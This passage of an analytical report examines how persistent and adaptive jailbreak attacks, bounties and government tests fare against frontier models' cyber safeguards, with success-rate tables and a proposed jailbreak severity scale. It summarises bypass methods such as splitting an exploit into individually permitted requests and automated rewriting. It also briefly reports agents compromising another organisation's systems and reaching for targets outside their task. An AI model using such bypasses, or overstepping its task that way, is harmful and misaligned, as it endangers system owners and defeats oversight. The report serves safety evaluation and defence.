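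The results of the two hacking-related experiments are therefore consistent. Yang and colleagues used the same sequence of steps for every model and found that most became more cautious. Li, Zhang and their co-authors adapted each conversation until the model complied or they reached the turn limit. Increased caution after a fixed sequence is weak evidence that a model would withstand an attacker who can choose a different one.

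### Information about the user

What a model reads about the person asking can also make it more or less willing to help. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) kept the tasks the same and added a short biography of the user, with or without a statement that the user had a mental health condition. Most models refused harmful tasks more often with this information. But the extra caution could disappear under a jailbreak, when one model, DeepSeek 3.2, refused nothing, whatever the biography contained. Research described earlier found that harmless memories made models less safe, so it is not predictable whether stored information about a user will make a model more or less safe.

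Truthfully telling a model that security work is authorised can make it less likely to help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate prompts from a competition in which students defend real computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused or gave vague help in 21.8% of cases in which the student mentioned being authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when asking for something sensitive, so the researchers also removed the statements from the refused prompts and asked again. The rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. If they retried only the refused prompts, the rate could not have risen, and some of the fall may be due to chance. Even so, the models did not treat a claim of permission as a reliable reason to help.

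### The limits of fixed histories

When researchers keep the final request the same, they can attribute a difference in the answers to the earlier text. In 3R-Bench, that text consisted of two identical exchanges, which few real users would produce. A person in an ordinary chat can provoke a refusal but usually cannot write an acceptance for the model, although developers who call some models directly can. The effect of refusals is therefore more relevant to ordinary users than the effect of acceptances.

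Models may also notice that somebody else wrote their earlier replies. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' replies that contradicted their usual answers to harmless questions, such as which kind of video game they preferred. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on the insertion method, and never misidentified its own text as inserted. It also often returned to its usual answer without identifying the insertion, as it did in 28% of cases where the researchers had invented a complete earlier reply. If models discount invented replies, experiments that use them would underestimate the effect of a real history. If a forged reply instead makes a model suspicious, the experiments could either underestimate or overestimate that effect.

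Developers can avoid invented histories by using real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing an older model's last reply from a real conversation and having a new model write a replacement. OpenAI used this method to predict how often its GPT-5 models would misbehave in 20 ways, such as producing sexual content or lying about their use of tools. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The histories still came from a different model, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, found that this accounted for errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. The largest errors had other causes, mainly differences between the simulated system and the real one.

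Real histories would also make the test harder for models to recognise. GPT-5.2 labelled nearly all of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of genuine ones. Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's data, though the company got useful but less accurate predictions from 100,000 publicly available conversations. The method cannot measure anything that happens less often than about once in 200,000 messages, so it would miss rare jailbreaks. It also regenerates only one reply, so it cannot show how the user would have responded to a refusal.

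The questions in 3R-Bench also limit its conclusions. They all come from one English-language site whose users mostly write careful technical questions, and the experts discarded any they could not agree on. Criminals may ask differently, and requests in other languages may produce different results. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the eight tested models, classified the replies. The experts confirmed all 200 labels they checked, but these came only from the direct questions and the invented refusals and acceptances. They did not check replies to the tasks split into steps, which produced the most surprising result.

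The researchers also did not test whether the instructions worked. *CyberDualEval* (2026) records both whether a model refuses each phase of a task and whether the resulting exploit succeeds. DeepSeek's exploits worked in 14 of 24 cases in one group of tasks and 15 of 27 in a second group. When DeepSeek was given a demonstration of the flaw, its exploits worked in 26 of the 27 cases in the second group. Earlier text can therefore affect a model's ability to help as well as its willingness. A partial answer from one turn may help an attacker more than any change in the model's willingness, and 3R-Bench would not detect this.

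Fixed conversations also become outdated. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found that one set, written to make models abandon correct answers, almost never worked on newer models within a year of its release. Methods that chose each message in response to the model still caused failures in 45%, 19% and 77% of attempts on three kinds of task. Fixed conversations are therefore better for finding out why an answer changed than for estimating how often a persistent user will succeed. That estimate requires testers who adapt to the model's replies.

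## Outside tests in which the tester keeps trying

An attacker can read a refusal and try something else. Researchers, security companies and government bodies imitate this in adaptive tests, where the tester chooses each message after seeing the model's last reply. These tests come closest to measuring whether a model keeps refusing a persistent attacker, although few report results for hacking requests separately.

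### How an adaptive test works

The tester starts with a list of forbidden goals, such as a working program that exploits a particular weakness. For each goal, a person or an attacking model sends a message, reads the reply and writes another. After a refusal the tester may continue the conversation, return to an earlier point in it or start again. The attempt ends when the tester succeeds or runs out of turns, time or money. A judge, usually another AI model, decides whether any reply gave the forbidden help.

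The number of prompts allowed and the judge's rules can affect the result as much as the choice of model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, shows both effects. Franco (2026) used open models stripped of their refusals to attack Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests on ten subjects, including cybersecurity. One method reworded each request once, while another could run eight parallel series of up to 12 rewrites, for a maximum of 96 prompts. Franco counts either as a single attempt.

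A third method was a branching search of up to three rounds, and just over half of its successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first round. In this kind of search, the attacker writes its first prompts before seeing any reply, so these successes probably did not depend on learning from refusals. The easy requests succeeded early and most of the others failed in every round, so the simple formula for repeated tries would overstate what further rounds add.

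An automatic scorer flagged possible successes, and five models from five companies then judged them. Franco counts a reply as a success only if at least four of the five judged it harmful. The table shows how the success rate changes with the number of votes required, for the two methods used on all three tested models.

| Model | At least 1 vote | At least 3 votes | At least 4 votes | All 5 votes |
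|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

The rate for Opus 4.8 varies more than sevenfold for the same replies, depending on how many votes are required. Opus 4.8 looks the weakest of the three models if one vote is enough, while Fable 5.1 does if three are needed. The strictest judge called 20% of the flagged replies harmful and the most lenient called 66.5% harmful, so two tests using one judge each could report very different rates for identical replies. The judges also saw only the replies the scorer had flagged, so the table leaves out any success the scorer missed.

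### Fixed and adaptive attacks on hacking requests

About 730 of Franco's requests concerned cybersecurity, including malware, exploits, phishing and attacks on AI systems. The success rates for these requests, with four votes required, were as follows:

| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.5% | 0.0% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewording | 7.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
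| Repeated rewriting | 18.5% | 0.3% (partial run) | Not run |
| Branching search | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Fixed disguises, which change every request in the same way, almost never worked. Part of the difference from repeated rewriting is due to counting, because Franco tried six disguises on each request and counted each one as an attempt. But even if all 21 successes against Opus 4.8 had been on different requests, only about 3% of the requests would have got through, compared with 18.5% for repeated rewriting. A test that uses only fixed disguises would therefore badly underestimate what an adaptive attacker could get from Opus 4.8.

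The two Fable models complied with at most about 1% of hacking requests. Anthropic's filters may account for much of this low rate. Across all subjects, Fable 5 returned nothing in 44% of attempts with the two shared methods, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Franco treats an empty response as the model declining to engage and did not set out to test production filters. But a model's own refusal normally arrives as text, so Anthropic's filters may have caused many of the empty responses.

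Among attempts that drew a response, the branching search succeeded about 10% of the time against both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so most of Fable 5's advantage under that method came from answering less often. These rates cover all ten subjects together, and Franco gives no equivalent figures for hacking alone.

Fable 5.1's higher overall rate is harder to interpret. Franco tested it some months later with a newer attacking model, which may have been more effective. Franco also dropped the repeated rewriting because of its cost, though an attacker with more money could have continued it.

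### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

The networking company Cisco has published widely quoted figures on how often persistent attacks succeed. It also sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need additional protection. Its first large test, in 2025, covered open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, success rates for attacks over several turns ranged from 25.86% against Google's model to 92.78% against Mistral's, two to ten times the rates for single prompts.

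*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) extended the work to 15 closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and about 466 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns.

| Model | Success with one prompt | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| xAI Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
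| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| xAI Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Five Anthropic Claude models | 2.19% to 3.64% | 11.16% to 16.20% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 and the Claude models look almost equally safe in the first column, but GPT-5.4 failed about twice as often in the second, so a buyer who relied on single-prompt scores would have missed the difference. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved its failure rate over several turns. The type of attack mattered less than the model. Across all 15 models, the five main types succeeded between 20% and 30% of the time, while for any one type the gap between the most and least resistant models was at least 79 percentage points.

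Persistence may not be the only reason GPT-5.4 was nine times easier to break over several turns than with one prompt. The Amazon models resisted attacks much better over several turns than with one prompt. Extra turns can't make a tester less successful if the tester can start with the same prompt, so the two tests must have differed in their requests or methods. Those differences may also account for some of GPT-5.4's increase.

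The rates over several turns are also less precise than the number of attacks suggests. Conley and Chang calculate a 95% margin of error in the standard way,

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n],

where p is the measured rate and n the number of attacks. For GPT-5.4 this gives about 4 points either way. The formula assumes that attacks are independent, but each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average, and attacks in the same conversation may well succeed or fail together. In the worst case the sample is really the roughly 97 conversations per model, and the margin grows to almost 9 points. GPT-5.4's rate would still be far above 2.74%, but the differences among the five Claude models could easily be due to chance. Counting attacks can also understate an attacker's prospects, because a conversation with one success and four failures adds only one success in five.

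Cisco's report gives no separate rate for hacking. Attack success rates in its categories range from 61% for murder to less than 4% for bomb threats. Most categories had only about five attacks per model, so one more success would raise a model's rate in that category by 20 points. The researchers also used the recorded outcomes without judging the replies again.

The test measured models without the filters that surround them in finished products. Cisco's conclusion that none of the 15 "can be characterized as safe under iterative attack" is fair for the models themselves, but the test doesn't show how often the same attacks would get past a provider's filters. The figures show how models behaved in early 2026. Newer models have since replaced those in the table, most recently Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which the company announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

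### Government testers

Government testers have attacked Anthropic's complete system, including its filters, with a focus on hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had brief access to the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards before the June 2026 launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reproduces AISI's own account.

Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, such as finding and exploiting security weaknesses. In about two more days, they extended the jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model uses software tools, and the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps. They could not reliably get it to complete a long task, but they were still modifying the jailbreak when Fable 5 launched.

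AISI calls these results interim. It had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks, so it warns against comparing Fable 5 with other models by the hours it spent. The results still show that skilled people could get past the filters quickly for some requests. Anthropic had said it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but they did not do so on single questions.

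For serious crime, completing long tasks matters more than answering single questions. AISI separately tested early versions of Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, and judged them capable of attacking small, poorly secured company networks once they had access. The model completed one simulated attack of this kind in 6 of 10 tries. A jailbreak that only gets single questions answered gives an attacker much less help, although a skilled attacker might be able to do the remaining steps without the model.

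Another outside partner, which Anthropic does not name, tested the same safeguards by sending Fable 5 harmful hacking requests one at a time, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The model complied with none. AISI's testers, who could develop their own attack, got answers within hours. As in Franco's tests of Opus 4.8, resistance to known methods did not reliably predict resistance to a tester who adapts.

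AISI's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested both the original and revised safeguards after the dispute over the jailbreak that Amazon reported. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gives no tasks, hours or success rates, so the judgement is hard to weigh. It is compatible with AISI's result, since safeguards can be stronger than any other model's and still fail against experts.

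Government testers also build on partial successes. In September 2025, Anthropic described automated systems, built by CAISI and AISI teams, that improve an attack step by step. The testers used one to turn a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic then used that jailbreak to improve its safeguards. A weak jailbreak is therefore worth fixing even if it does little harm, because an attacker can develop it into a better one.

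This kind of help depends on access before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1, the next version, before its launch in September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports this more cautiously. AISI can still find faults after a launch, but by then attackers can look for them too.

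### Paid testers and public bounties

Anthropic also pays companies and individuals to attack its cyber safeguards. Its card for Fable 5 describes several of these tests, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes later ones. Many of the June testers attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with very similar safeguards.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty run with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
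| Private bounty run with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs, June | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least five days | One exploit of a Firefox weakness, and jailbreaks on simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs, June | Fable 5 or similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| Trajectory Labs, September | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
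| 10a Labs, September | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |

None of these testers found a universal jailbreak. In the public bounty, two of about 100,000 attempts succeeded, both on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses. That rate is weak evidence of how often a real attacker would succeed, because the participants worked under two limits. They had no direct programming access to the model, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A criminal with an ordinary developer account would face neither limit, although Anthropic might close the account.

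The Firefox exploit is the clearest case of persistence succeeding. Trajectory Labs first developed its approach against an earlier version of the safeguards, then needed five days to make it work against the version that Anthropic launched. The filters made the attack laborious but did not prevent it, and the method did not work for other kinds of task. An attacker might accept that much work for one valuable exploit, but would have to repeat much of it to get many different kinds of help.

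Gray Swan also tested Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker that tried to get answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones, though the true success rate on harmful questions could still be as high as about 3%. In 24 other scenarios, the attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify known weaknesses and sometimes demonstrate them, which Anthropic's policy allows, but did not get a working exploit.

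### When does an answer count as a break?

Developers often object, sometimes correctly, that testers count answers that are harmless or available to anyone elsewhere. In Cisco's single-prompt test, success rates were highest for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, which are poor evidence about hacking. In Franco's study, judges confirmed only 15.5% of the Opus 4.8 replies that the scorer had flagged during repeated rewriting, so the success rate would have been more than six times as high without the judges' review.

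Anthropic has made this objection about particular jailbreaks of Fable 5. It found that all eight other models it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers an earlier case, in which a hacker announced a jailbreak soon after the launch and Anthropic denied that it was a real one.

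Judges can also mistake a success for a refusal. Franco read a sample of confirmed successes against Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied what the user had asked for. A judge who read only the opening would have recorded a refusal. Repeated rewriting of hacking requests also produced 134 successes against Opus 4.8 under Franco's strict rule, so lenient scoring does not explain that result.

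The objection also conflates two questions: whether the safeguard worked as its developer intended, and how much its failure helps an attacker. If the developer meant to block a request and the user got the answer by persisting, the safeguard failed, even if the answer was in textbooks. How much that failure helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could have done without it. A safeguard can fail often in a test while giving attackers little help, and it is often unclear which of the two a published figure measures.

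Anthropic's proposed severity scale addresses the second question by scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed scale yet. The demonstration in Amazon's report would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could match it. AISI's jailbreak is harder to score because the institute's published account does not compare the answers with what other models would give.

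Trajectory Labs' test of Fable 5.1 shows that the number of breaks can depend heavily on who applies the definition. The company reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and accepted none as a violation of its policy. In one, the model had found and fixed a weakness, which the policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had divided the work into requests that were each permitted, without showing Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. Requests that stated the aim triggered the filters. Six of the ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one, but a less capable model supplied the critical parts.

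Anthropic expects weaker models to produce comparable results on their own, and so argues that Fable 5.1 added little. That is plausible, since every task concerned a publicly documented weakness. But the card reports no trial in which the weaker model attempted the same tasks unaided, which would have been the obvious check. If it had failed, that would have suggested that it needed Fable 5.1's harmless-looking contributions to succeed.

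The result also depends on what counts as a break. Fable 5.1's safeguards held in all 11 cases if a break requires at least one reply that the policy forbids, but in seven if it means that the tester finished with a working exploit. Under the first definition, an attacker who never asks for anything forbidden cannot cause a break, even if the permitted replies add up to a working exploit.

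## How developers' safeguards and test results changed from 2022 to 2026

Outside testers attack the safeguards a company has at the time, which change with almost every new model. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it relied mainly on trained refusals and a general moderation filter that warned about or blocked some kinds of unsafe content. Within days, users were getting past the refusals by asking the model to play a character. Since then, developers have added safeguards mostly in response to such failures or because a new model could do more damage than the last.

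| Date | What developers added | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Trained refusals and a moderation filter in ChatGPT | Base models rarely refuse |
| 2023 to 2024 | Training against jailbreaks and on written policies | Role play and other jailbreaks |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions in Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make such weapons |
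| August 2025 | Safe-completion training in GPT-5 | Yes-or-no refusals worked badly for dual-use requests |
| February 2026 | Separate cyber safeguards and trusted access for GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's first model with "High" cyber capability |
| April 2026 | Access to Claude Mythos Preview for selected organisations only | A large advance in hacking ability |
| June 2026 | A much larger safety margin for Claude Fable 5 | The first public release of a Mythos-class model |
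| July 2026 | Activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 | Cyber abuse, and universal jailbreaks that automated attackers had found |
| September 2026 | Stronger trained refusals in GPT-6 Astra, and a stricter boundary for higher-risk accounts | OpenAI's first model with "Critical" cyber capability |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's pause on general release of new frontier models | Misuse filters that needed improvement |

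The strongest filters of 2025 covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while developers still relied mainly on trained refusals and account bans to prevent misuse for hacking. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The skill of finding bugs also helps find the ones an intruder can exploit, so the risk grew as models improved at programming. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since.

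In April, Anthropic went further and gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. They used it to secure software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Restricting access works better against a persistent attacker than any refusal, because someone without access cannot prompt the model at all, but it also shuts out most defenders. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had held Mythos back for four months for safety.

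With Fable 5, released on 9 June, Anthropic tried to give the public a model of this class without its hacking abilities. In Anthropic's tests, the underlying model engaged in deception or cooperated with misuse about as rarely as the older Opus 4.8. But it was far more capable, so a failure to refuse could do more harm. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on filters, and in the month before launch it doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. In the system card, quoted by SC Media, the company said breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult" but not impossible.

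### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Fable 5 was publicly available for about three days. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials about a report in which Amazon researchers described getting past the model's safeguards. The fullest account of what followed is Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which relies largely on unnamed sources. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand, and a source close to Anthropic said nobody had objected.

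On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

Export controls normally keep technology from leaving a country, but these also barred foreign nationals inside the United States, including many Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

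Anthropic and other companies spent the next two weeks reviewing Amazon's evidence with the government. On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### Was it a jailbreak?

Amazon's evidence consisted of one exploit demonstration and several software weaknesses that Fable 5 had found. Anthropic told officials that the technique was fairly simple, that it worked with other models, and that it did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had found the weaknesses by asking what ordinary defenders would ask, and that AI models must be able to help defenders this way.

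A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying the company was "overly confident" and dismissed the finding as isolated. The source said the government would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. An administration official said other companies' models were not national security threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set.

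Anthropic was judging what the researchers had actually obtained, while the government was worried about what else a Mythos-class model might do for someone who got past its filters. Anthropic's later tests, in which much weaker models produced the same results, support its view that these were little help to an attacker. The government's concern was also reasonable, since government testers had already turned a weak jailbreak of an earlier Anthropic system into a universal one. But Amazon's report was an odd reason to act on that concern, because the jailbreak the UK AI Security Institute had developed before the launch looks at least as serious, and neither Anthropic nor Axios mentions it as a reason for the controls.

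Amazon's technique was a jailbreak if that means any way of getting help that the safeguards should have withheld. On 30 June, Anthropic described the behaviour as borderline, one of the tasks that Fable 5 blocks as a safety margin although they are unlikely to be dangerous. The safeguards therefore failed to block something they should have, even if it was only within that margin. The exploit demonstration is harder to dismiss as part of the margin, because Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should refuse or block.

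The limits on use have since changed. By September, Fable 5.1's filters let any user search for weaknesses in source code, and Anthropic's policy permitted the model to write inputs that demonstrate a known weakness. Some of what alarmed officials in June may therefore have been allowed three months later.

### What changed before the return

The main technical change was the retrained classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false refusals. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may provide information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to the technique as Amazon's researchers described it, so attackers who vary it may succeed more often.

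Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to any model that advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, before releasing it. The company will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It has also started a public programme for reporting possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is setting up a team to monitor the most important reporting channels around the clock.

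These arrangements should reveal jailbreaks sooner. The episode also gave developers a reason to block more requests, even if that means more false refusals, because a company can lose its best product within a day over a minor jailbreak. One person familiar with the controls told Axios they were a "de-facto licensing regime," and the administration official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government.

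### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic is drafting its proposed severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and has published an early version called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

Four criteria determine the level.

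| Criterion | High score | Low or zero score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output is as good as an expert's or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences | The attacker gains little or nothing beyond existing tools |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | It works for a single weakness |
| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work, and the technique succeeds almost at once | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries |
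| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The first and third criteria concern different skills. A jailbreak might give expert hacking help but take great skill with chat models to use, or it might be easy to use but give little hacking help. Capability gain is also lower if the model produces many answers and only some are correct, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out the correct ones.

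The scorer adds the four scores and converts the total to a level. Reviewers may raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if, for example, developers cannot fix the problem soon or a narrow jailbreak has uncovered a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

One of Anthropic's hypothetical examples uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a popular piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. In the example, a user jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find this flaw. Every scanner already detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy the technique is to find or use. The same jailbreak would have been more serious in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw, because the attacker would have gained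 much more from it.

By this reasoning, the jailbreak that preceded Fable 5's withdrawal might also be CJS-0. The scale is worth having because it requires trying the same tasks on other models first, and officials who had done that could have learned this before they imposed the controls.

The scale is less useful for judging whether refusals hold, because it measures how much harm a failure could do, not how often safeguards fail. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model also has an interest in low scores, and the scores depend heavily on which existing tools it chooses for comparison.

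Another weakness is how retries are scored. In the version Anthropic outlined on 30 June, a jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low for ease of weaponisation. A script can easily automate retries, so a jailbreak that works once in 200 tries might score too low.

### GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak tests

No single test tracks refusals from 2022 to 2026. Developers replace a test when new models get nearly everything right, and they also revise policies, test requests and grading rules. OpenAI warns that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones. The best comparisons are between models given the same test, and those models are usually only months apart.

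OpenAI reports its largest recent improvement for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level, which means it can, with suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, OpenAI found that Astra could break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

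Another reason for OpenAI's caution was what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which its AI agents compromised another organisation's systems while taking a hacking test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and later built a test with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra in none. The test measures whether a model stays within its task, not whether it refuses a user who asks for help with a crime.

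On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Sol therefore failed to refuse 41% of requests, nearly five times Astra's 8.5%.

The improvement is probably real, but the way OpenAI builds such tests may exaggerate it. The figures probably come from the fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity described in the company's system card, or from a similar set. Attacking models wrote those prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it therefore expects those models to score low. A new model with different weaknesses would do better on such prompts even if it were no stronger overall. Half the prompts came from an attacker not used in training, but that does not remove this advantage.

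In a second test, which is closer to what a persistent user does, attacking models talk with Astra over several turns and change their strategy in response to its answers. OpenAI gives the attacker n attempts and counts the defence as successful only if all of them fail. If attempts were independent and the refusal rates from the cyber tests applied, a model that withstands 91.5% of attempts would withstand ten in a row about 41% of the time, and one that withstands 59% would do so about 0.5% of the time.

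OpenAI reports that Astra improved on earlier models in the multi-turn test too. This is better evidence of general resistance than the 91.5% figure, because the attackers adapted to the model they were attacking and differed considerably from those used in training.

Both tests in the system card leave out the filters that OpenAI runs in production. This isolates the effect of training, but the results overstate how often a ChatGPT user would get harmful help. Multiplying the failure rates of the training and the filters would not reliably give the combined rate, because both may miss the same prompts.

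### Results for Claude models

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, released in September, show less improvement in security. In the main test against a persistent attacker, a model without refusals stands in for a human tester. It can send up to 400 messages to the protected model, learns when the filters have blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation. The tasks include ransomware, data theft and exploiting known weaknesses, all in an isolated environment. An automatic check, rather than an AI judge's opinion of a reply, determines whether the attacker achieved its goal.

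Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in this test, but its underlying model, Mythos 5.1, was more capable. Without safeguards, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full exploit in 98.0% of trials on weaknesses in an old version of the Firefox browser, up from 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 52.4% for Opus 5. An attacker who gets past equally strong filters may therefore get more capable help. Anthropic also reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but this covers only the highest of the five severity levels.

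The clearer gains were for legitimate users. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. Like Opus 5, it allows users to look for weaknesses in source code, the form in which people write programs. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers more often have only that version. In effect, the filters use possession of the source code as a rough sign of permission. The sign is imperfect because anyone can download open-source code, and some people have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program.

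Other results got worse. Anthropic sent its models harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and measured the share of replies that did not help with the harm. It tested each model alone and, when possible, on Claude.ai, whose system prompt (standing instructions the model reads before the conversation) includes safety advice. Neither setup included the production filters. In the first column, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model.

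| Model | Harmless replies, no system prompt | Harmless replies, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | Not available there |

Without the system prompt, the newest model failed nearly 50% more often than Opus 5. Most of that gap came from questions about illegal drugs, not hacking. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details, often while discouraging drug use. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and some of the replies may have done little harm. The system prompt cut the failure rate from 5.3% to 0.5%. Developers who use the model directly get this benefit only if they write similar instructions.

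A test in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is more relevant to hacking. Anthropic gave each model 61 malicious requests and 61 benign or dual-use ones, and ran each one ten times without the additional safeguards used in production.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
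| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |

Mythos 5.1 refused more malicious requests than Opus 5 and about as many as Mythos 5, so the overall decline in the first test does not show that refusals of hacking requests declined. Still, nearly one run in ten did not end in a refusal, although the requests were plainly malicious and the test involved no persistent attacker.

### Claims of permission and longer conversations

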